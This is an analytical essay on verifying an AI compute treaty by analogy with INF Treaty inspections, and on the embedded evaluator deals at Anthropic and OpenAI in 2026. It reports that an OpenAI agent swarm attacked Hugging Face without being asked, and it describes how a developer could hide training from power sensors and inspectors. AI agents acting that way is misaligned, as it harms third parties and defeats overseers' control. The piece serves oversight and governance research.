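Site owners cannot properly judge an inspection demand until they know what inspectors would see. AI companies would face this problem under any treaty that limited how they build their most capable systems. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Its developer sets them through training, which involves running text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The same chips, in the same data centres, can then run the finished model to answer customers' questions.

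Suppose a treaty banned training any model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a treaty can control computing hardware more easily than data or algorithms because it is physical. They cite the INF Treaty as a precedent several times.

### How quickly a developer could reach the cap

Take a developer with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, that achieves 40% of that speed in practice:

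100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

If inspectors came every three months, the developer could complete three 29-day training runs between visits. Surprise visits would help only somewhat, because inspectors who came on four random days a year would still miss a given run about 72% of the time. With twenty visits a year, the INF Treaty's initial quota for a whole country, they would miss it about 19% of the time, even if they spent every visit on this one building. A team that did arrive during the run would see racks of working servers, which look the same whether they are training a model or serving customers.

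The developer could also reach the cap in about 289 days using only 10,000 of the site's chips. Inspectors would therefore have to account for small shares of the site's capacity over long periods.

### What inspectors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the developer did the work it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that the known chips did nothing else, and that there are no hidden chips. The last task corresponds to suspect-site inspection in the 1987 talks, while the others concern declared sites.

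Counting chips is the easiest part of an inspection. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting them and installing security cameras immediately if governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready for use, though inspections take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. There are already millions of AI chips, so Harack and colleagues suggest one full check of each data centre, followed by visits to small samples. Inspectors could recognize individual chips by methods as simple as photographing glitter glued to them.

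But a chip count shows only how much computing a site could do. In a year, the 100,000 chips could perform more than 12 times as many operations as the cap allows for one model. All of those operations would be legal if the developer divided them among enough models or used them to serve customers.

Inspectors could use power meters to measure how hard the chips were working and compare this with the declared work. But with a measurement error of 5%, they could overlook computation equivalent to 5,000 of the site's 100,000 chips, enough to reach the cap in about 19 months. At a site with a million chips, the same error could hide the equivalent of 50,000 chips, enough to reach it in 58 days. Baker, Kulp and colleagues accept that such measurements suit only agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share. This share becomes more dangerous as data centres grow and developers learn to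 train equally capable models with less computation.

To find out whether any single model had exceeded the cap, inspectors would need the developer's records. The cap applies to a model's whole history, so they would have to add up all the stages of its training, including later adjustments. Under the scheme of Baker, Kulp and colleagues, developers would declare their weights, training code, training data and the data from customers' use, but would do so through technology designed to hide the contents from inspectors.

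Undeclared sites would remain a problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary that lists the INF Treaty among its precedents, would gather almost all AI chips into monitored facilities. According to the commentary, this should be fairly easy to verify for large data centres, because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. Smaller ones are harder to verify, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could divide a large training run among several of them.

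Inspectors would have an advantage they lacked with the SS-20, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces most of the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, which could reveal that someone was diverting large numbers to a hidden site. Chips that companies bought before the treaty would be harder to trace.

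### What the checks would expose

Each kind of access would reveal something useful to a rival or a thief:

| Access | What inspectors would learn about compliance | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Walking through the data centre | Number of chips and how they are connected | Layout, locks, cameras and other details of physical security |
| Power readings | How hard the chips are working, and when | Size and timing of training runs |
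| Network traffic | What enters and leaves the site | Customers' questions and documents, weaknesses in computer security |
| Training records | Total operations used for each model | Training methods and sources of data |
| The model itself | Whether it is the declared model | The weights |

Harack and colleagues think it very unlikely that inspectors would learn highly sensitive information just by walking through a data centre. This is convincing for the weights and training methods, which nobody can see by looking at a server, but less so for security, because a visitor who knows where the cameras and network cables are could help someone break in later.

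The weights are the most valuable thing an inspector could take. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, occupies about two terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive or could be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. An inspector who copied them would have the model without paying to train it, and the owner might not notice, because the original would still be there.

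The weights file is so large that copying it would take about two billion days if the host limited the inspectors' equipment to sending out one kilobyte a day. But this limit would do little to protect the other secrets. A researcher could describe a valuable training method in a few sentences, and a stolen password is only a few bytes. Inspectors could also remember either one without any equipment.

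Customer data raises a different problem because it belongs to people and businesses that never agreed to an inspection. They would be in a similar position to the NATO allies in 1987, whose secrets were at risk under a treaty between two other governments. AI companies could also resist inspections to protect their own interests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how American drug companies, worried about trade secrets, lobbied in the 1990s against adding inspections to the ban on biological weapons.

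### How models differ from missiles

American inspectors at Votkinsk learned a lot about the SS-25, but they took home only measurements. An inspector at an AI laboratory who copied a model's weights would have the model itself. The worst possible leak from an AI inspection is therefore much worse than any from an INF inspection, which weakens the comparison.

AI inspectors would also have no banned object to look for, such as an SS-20 in the wrong place. The violation would lie in what an AI chip computes, so a chip could be in the right place and on the right list and still be used to break the treaty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that experts developed a detector that could distinguish the SS-20 from the SS-25 by the neutrons from their warheads, and argues that no comparable measurement can detect an AI system's harmful effects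 in advance. A cap on computation avoids part of this difficulty because inspectors can measure computation without knowing what the model will do, but they would still need another way to decide whether 10²⁶ operations was a sensible limit.

Paul Nitze's argument that tests and training would reveal a hidden force does not transfer well to AI either. A developer could test a secretly trained model in the building where it was trained, out of satellites' view, and then copy it to other sites. Using the model at scale would still require many chips, so a violation might eventually become visible, but there could be much less time to respond.

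In other respects the comparison is close. A data centre under a computation cap could do legal and illegal work on the same machines, much as Votkinsk could have made banned missiles alongside legal ones. Because the cap limits computation rather than banning it, inspectors would have to count how much was used, as they would have had to count warheads if each side had kept 100.

The conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe would also be at least as severe at an AI laboratory. Deterring cheating would take more inspection, because a training run can be finished in a month and leave little evidence visible from outside. But an inspector can copy secrets in half an hour, so the host could safely allow less inspection. A deal would therefore depend heavily on equipment that can check compliance while revealing little else.

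### Methods for limiting what inspectors learn

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on computation in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They also attribute the INF Treaty's success to new equipment that checked missiles as they left a factory. This exaggerates the equipment's importance, since the Americans at Votkinsk worked for a long time without their X-ray machine. But the dispute over that machine supports Harack and colleagues' advice to develop such equipment before a treaty requires it.

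Under managed access, a host could escort inspectors, cover screens and let inspectors see only the racks they had come to count. These are ordinary precautions that could be used now, although Harack and colleagues note that negotiators would still have to work out AI-hardware equivalents of the covers and external measurements used in nuclear inspections. Managed access works less well for training records, because inspectors need to check the sensitive material itself.

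A sealed sensor attached to a chip's power supply can measure the chip's activity without reading its data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one Nvidia chip. He first recorded the electrical current during permitted work, then looked for anything that differed from the recording. His detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained forbidden training, including training he had tried to disguise. In a continuous test, it found all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds.

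The experiment used a model of only 168 million weights, and the person hiding the training did not adapt to the detector. If the operator corrupts the initial recording, the detector can miss hidden training without raising any alarm. The detector also gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that frequency held, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A working system would have to combine readings from many chips before anyone called in an inspector.

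Kimpson describes two other tests from 2026, which identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy. In both, detection fell sharply against some disguises that were new to the detectors, in one case to 43%.

Both governments would also have to trust the sensors. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest that the governments agree on a simple, public design, watch the sensors being made and take random samples apart. Precise monitoring might require a sensor for every chip, or millions in total.

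Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a monitored gateway, a device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would compute "hashes" (short codes that identify data without revealing them) for all the data passing through. The inspecting side would receive only the codes. It could later pick some of them and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where computers would check the data without showing them to the inspectors. If the operator produced altered data, the check would detect it because the data would not match the codes.

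Like portal monitoring, this would not stop a secret training run, but it would make it hard to get the resulting model out. Inspectors could also rely on small samples. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were. Optical splitters would let the operator see everything the device sent to the inspectors, so neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

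Inspectors could repeat random segments of a declared training run on separate chips to see whether they got the declared results. Repeating 1% of a run at the cap would take 10²⁴ operations, or about 29 days on 1,000 chips of the same speed. The inspecting side would supply and secure the chips, and the developer would control what information left the building.

Re-running recorded work can expose a false record, but not work the developer left out of the records, so inspectors would also need sensors or a gateway. Chips do not always produce exactly the same result twice, and a developer might be able to invent records that passed the test. Researchers have worked on such tests for several years, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues still listed jointly secured computing clusters among the things governments would have to build. Harack and colleagues propose a larger version, a neutral data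 centre that both sides would inspect and guard.

Some AI chips support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without seeing each other's information. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used it in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic, an American AI company, and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Chips could use related features to sign a record of the code and data used to produce a model. A limited version of this exists as open-source software.

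The pilot shows that a developer can submit to some tests without handing over its secrets, but it involved a cooperative company. A hostile government would try to break the chips' security. In their mid-2025 assessment, Baker, Kulp and colleagues expected that the government would probably succeed with existing chips. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of this technology and related security hardware. Hardware faults usually can't be repaired, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

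None of these devices can find an undeclared site. AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University in Sweden, suggests that unusual computing activity should trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because governments are often unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful protector. The Pentagon's consultants warned in 1983 of a similar reluctance. But the trigger depends on readings from monitored chips, which a hidden site would not have.

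Inspectors would still have to enter a suspected site to check it, and the site might be a military base or an intelligence agency. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI hardware away from such places so that inspections expose fewer unrelated secrets. They also assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will want to use AI for secret work, and those agencies may want the chips on their own premises.

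## What AI companies and governments have offered to open

In the second half of 2026, two leading AI companies agreed to let outsiders examine their systems from the inside. Engineers had not yet built most of the equipment that would let inspectors check compliance with a rule without learning secrets, so the companies took the simpler precaution of choosing the inspectors themselves.

### Four kinds of inspector

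An AI company may face four kinds of inspector. It can invite an outside evaluator, usually a small non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Its own government can send a regulator. An allied government can ask to test the company's models, or make access to information a condition of selling them in that country. Under a treaty, a rival state could send officials, as the Soviet Union sent inspectors to Magna.

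In 1987 the CIA, the FBI and the Pentagon objected to inspectors from a rival state. An American auditor in the same factories would have worried them much less. A company's willingness to admit an evaluator, a regulator or an ally is therefore weak evidence that it would admit Chinese officials. A refusal is stronger evidence that it would not, because a company that keeps something from evaluators it chose is very unlikely to show it to a rival government.

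### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and in July a swarm of AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

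He proposed three steps under the slogan "pacing the frontier", which was also the title of an open letter published in July. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether it followed its own safety rules and to examine models during and after training. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a good idea and said his company would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

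Unlike the American proposal of March 1987, the commitment did not depend on a rival's consent. Anthropic needed only an evaluator willing to come, and it had one in METR, a non-profit that had already reviewed several of its risk reports. Amodei had to expect that someone would accept the offer almost at once.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison makes the plan look a little better than it is, since bank supervisors work for a government and banks do not choose them.

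The companies then had to settle what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, much as Soviet escorts watched the Americans at Votkinsk. Another was to bar evaluators from working at a second company while embedded at the first.

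By 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position. It told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

A week later, Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see such material and give the public their reasoned conclusions. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could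 not access customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture (the design of their neural networks). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly challenge these redactions as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

Other evaluators got less access. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

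### What METR could publish

METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, appeared on 5 November 2026 and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators say they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

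METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is useful, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

Under this arrangement, METR's staff see a great deal, and Anthropic protects its secrets mainly by removing sensitive details from the report before anyone else reads it. This can work because METR does not sell AI models and would lose its access if it leaked. Redaction would not protect secrets from a rival state's inspectors, who would already have learned them. Protecting against those inspectors requires limiting what they see, which is the purpose of managed access and sealed sensors.

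### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI tried embedded evaluation before Altman made his promise. From 21 July to 11 August, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its AI agents. A second Reuters report, CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, describes the terms. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers had no independent right to disclose that it had done so.

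On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. According to the company's post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The terms vary a good deal:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, will place six people at OpenAI for four months. It will test four specific claims, such as whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect a model reasoning about subversion.
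- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also expects to test the company's monitoring again.
- Transluce, another research laboratory, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI applies late in training.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers.

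Critics quickly pointed out that this was not employee-like access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

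Apollo's other terms are mixed. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, risks security or harms its intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

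OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment. It said it expects to deepen the relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who often criticizes the company, was glad that it had voluntarily admitted credible evaluators. But he noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He thought this looked like a retreat and hoped he was wrong.

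The difference between the two companies resembles that between declared and suspect sites. Apollo may examine only agreed claims about specified models over specified periods. METR has broad access at Anthropic, except to certain subjects the company has excluded. Broad access allows an evaluator to follow leads that nobody anticipated.

OpenAI narrowed a broad promise over nine weeks, which invites comparison with August 1987. The evidence does not show that Altman expected to break the promise. OpenAI has called the agreements a first phase, and a company may sincerely announce a policy before its lawyers and security staff have worked out what it involves. As in 1987, though, the people responsible for protecting secrets seem to have settled the details only after the announcement.

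A dispute over staff has made outside access harder to judge. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva, says two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and no public evidence shows who is right. One of the dismissed men said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. Evaluators who rely on interviews would learn less from frightened employees, even if the company opened all its files.

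### Whether a chosen inspector is independent

A company that selects its inspectors can avoid the ones it fears most. It can also influence the others, who may want to be invited back. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, include a check on employment that misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore be negotiating for a well-paid job at the company while assessing its models. He also argues that no such rules can deal with the threat of losing future access.

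This is a criticism of the rules, not evidence that any particular evaluator has slanted its findings. METR's blunt account of the Anthropic redactions suggests that an evaluator can still embarrass the company that chose it.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already run a joint business group. Evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody should do this work for a company with which they have other significant business. Anthropic has been discussing arrangements in which non-profits fund the work themselves, which protects their independence but limits how many people they can send.

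### Domestic regulators and allies

On 29 September, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring and have a board committee oversee both. Each also agreed to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

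Under the accord, the companies promised to admit an inspector, but each could decide whom to admit and what to show. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. The accord's text says that it may make sense to turn the promised steps into law later.

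Amodei has asked for binding rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own development. The Decoder reports that he has separately argued that a government agency should be able to block or withdraw a dangerous model, under a system modeled on American aircraft certification.

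A company that asks for a law takes more risk than one that makes a promise, because the legislature may pass a stricter law than the company wanted. But the law would also bind its competitors. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first proposed slowing down. Karpf shares the worry about a commercial race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should police itself.

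Some governments can already demand information that companies have not offered. In November, California sued OpenAI over about 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, that it said showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can bring out internal documents, but usually long after the event.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 grants wider powers. The European Commission can require companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to hand over documents and information. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Because the Commission must protect trade secrets, outsiders may learn little about what it requests or receives. An American company that complies is protecting its European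 business, so its compliance would not show how it would respond to a voluntary request.

Allied governments have also tested American models by agreement. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the British and American AI safety institutes jointly examined a version of Anthropic's Claude before its release in 2024. They measured its skill at biology, hacking and software tasks and tried to get it to answer requests it should have refused. The tests did not require Anthropic to let a foreign government watch the model being trained.

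Competitors have given each other less access. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, but only those already public. This was closer to observing a Pershing missile site from outside than to entering it.

### China

Neither the US government nor any AI company is known to have offered Chinese inspectors access to an American AI laboratory. During Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei welcomed both steps. A hotline can help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it gives each government only the information the other decides to report.

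In his outline of global coordination, Amodei speaks of taking seriously "the challenges of verifying compliance", but he does not say who would enter whose laboratories. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants to restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, protect models better against theft, and curb unauthorised "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. These aims are compatible with a treaty, but they would make it hard to accept inspectors who could learn anything useful about building a model.

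The US and Chinese governments reacted coolly to the idea of slowing down AI development. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude it from global governance. Neither was responding to a specific inspection proposal, so these reactions don't show how either government would answer one.

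### How well prepared the offers are

A government or company that expects its offer to be taken up has reason to run trials, prepare its sites, spend money and settle the legal terms. The offers made in 2026 compare as follows:

| Offer | Trials | Preparation | Money | Legal terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to METR | Reviews of risk reports since 2025 | Hardware, office space and system access for six people | Anthropic has discussed pilots in which non-profits fund themselves | Agreed rules on findings and redactions; no law requires access |
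| OpenAI to four assessors | Two examinations in summer 2026 | Approved staff, models and documents | Unclear | Signed agreements that differ by assessor |
| Signatories of the White House accord to an external auditor | None specified | None specified | None specified | Voluntary and unenforceable |
| Any American company or the US government to Chinese inspectors | None known | None known | None known | None known |

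Anthropic's offer has the best evidence behind it. For its 2025 review, METR received an unredacted risk report, a draft internal critique of that report and written answers, and it interviewed key employees. A year later, METR staff were working inside the company. Anthropic thus tested limited access before granting wider access, which the United States did not do with suspect-site inspection in 1987.

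OpenAI also ran useful trials. Besides the three-week exercise, it let three researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack on site for only six days in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered worse than a human researcher's. Access to records is less useful if inspectors don't have time to read them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes the same point about resources, and adds that evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when they make decisions.

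None of these trials involved a hostile visitor. The evaluators wanted the companies to become safer and had agreed to keep company secrets. A more relevant exercise would give experienced intelligence officers a Chinese inspector's rights at an American data centre, then ask them what they had learned. No such exercise is publicly known, nor is any survey of what a rival state's inspectors could learn at each company's sites, though a security agency might have carried out either in secret.

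### Whether AI laboratories would repeat 1987

Public argument in 2026 was mostly about evaluators and domestic regulation, so the expectation that 1987 will repeat is partly an inference. Trade secrets were already the main difficulty between the companies and the inspectors they had chosen. One person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. If Anthropic removes evidence from a public report because it could help other developers, it would have at least as much reason to withhold that evidence from officials of the country where some of those developers work.

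Security agencies that use AI for secret work would also object, and a president who describes AI as a race to be won would have trouble overruling them. Their silence so far is weak evidence that they would accept inspection, since the CIA and the Department of Energy were also publicly silent in March 1987.

Those who think AI differs from the missile case can point to the incidents of 2026. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. An AI company can therefore gain from letting outsiders examine its unfinished work. OpenAI said that findings from METR and Redwood had helped it strengthen its safeguards. A Soviet inspector at Martin Marietta would not have benefited the company in this way, because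 the treaty gave him no reason to help it improve its missiles.

This difference applies mainly to friendly inspectors. A Chinese official who discovered a flaw in an American company's security might report it to Beijing rather than to the company. The company can get the same help from METR at less risk.

The argument from shared danger is stronger. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm than the one in July could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, each government has reason to worry about accidents in the other's laboratories as well as deliberate attacks, and each might accept some exposure in return for a warning. In 1987 each side mostly feared what the other might do on purpose. But a government will accept that exposure only if it believes in the danger, and Amodei's estimate is a forecast, made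 while he runs one of the companies.

With better equipment, security agencies that would refuse a visit from Chinese engineers might accept sealed sensors instead. But none of the access granted in 2026 tested such equipment against a state trying to cheat.

If Beijing proposed reciprocal visits, American officials would have to decide how much of the companies' laboratories they could show, and there is no public sign that they have decided.
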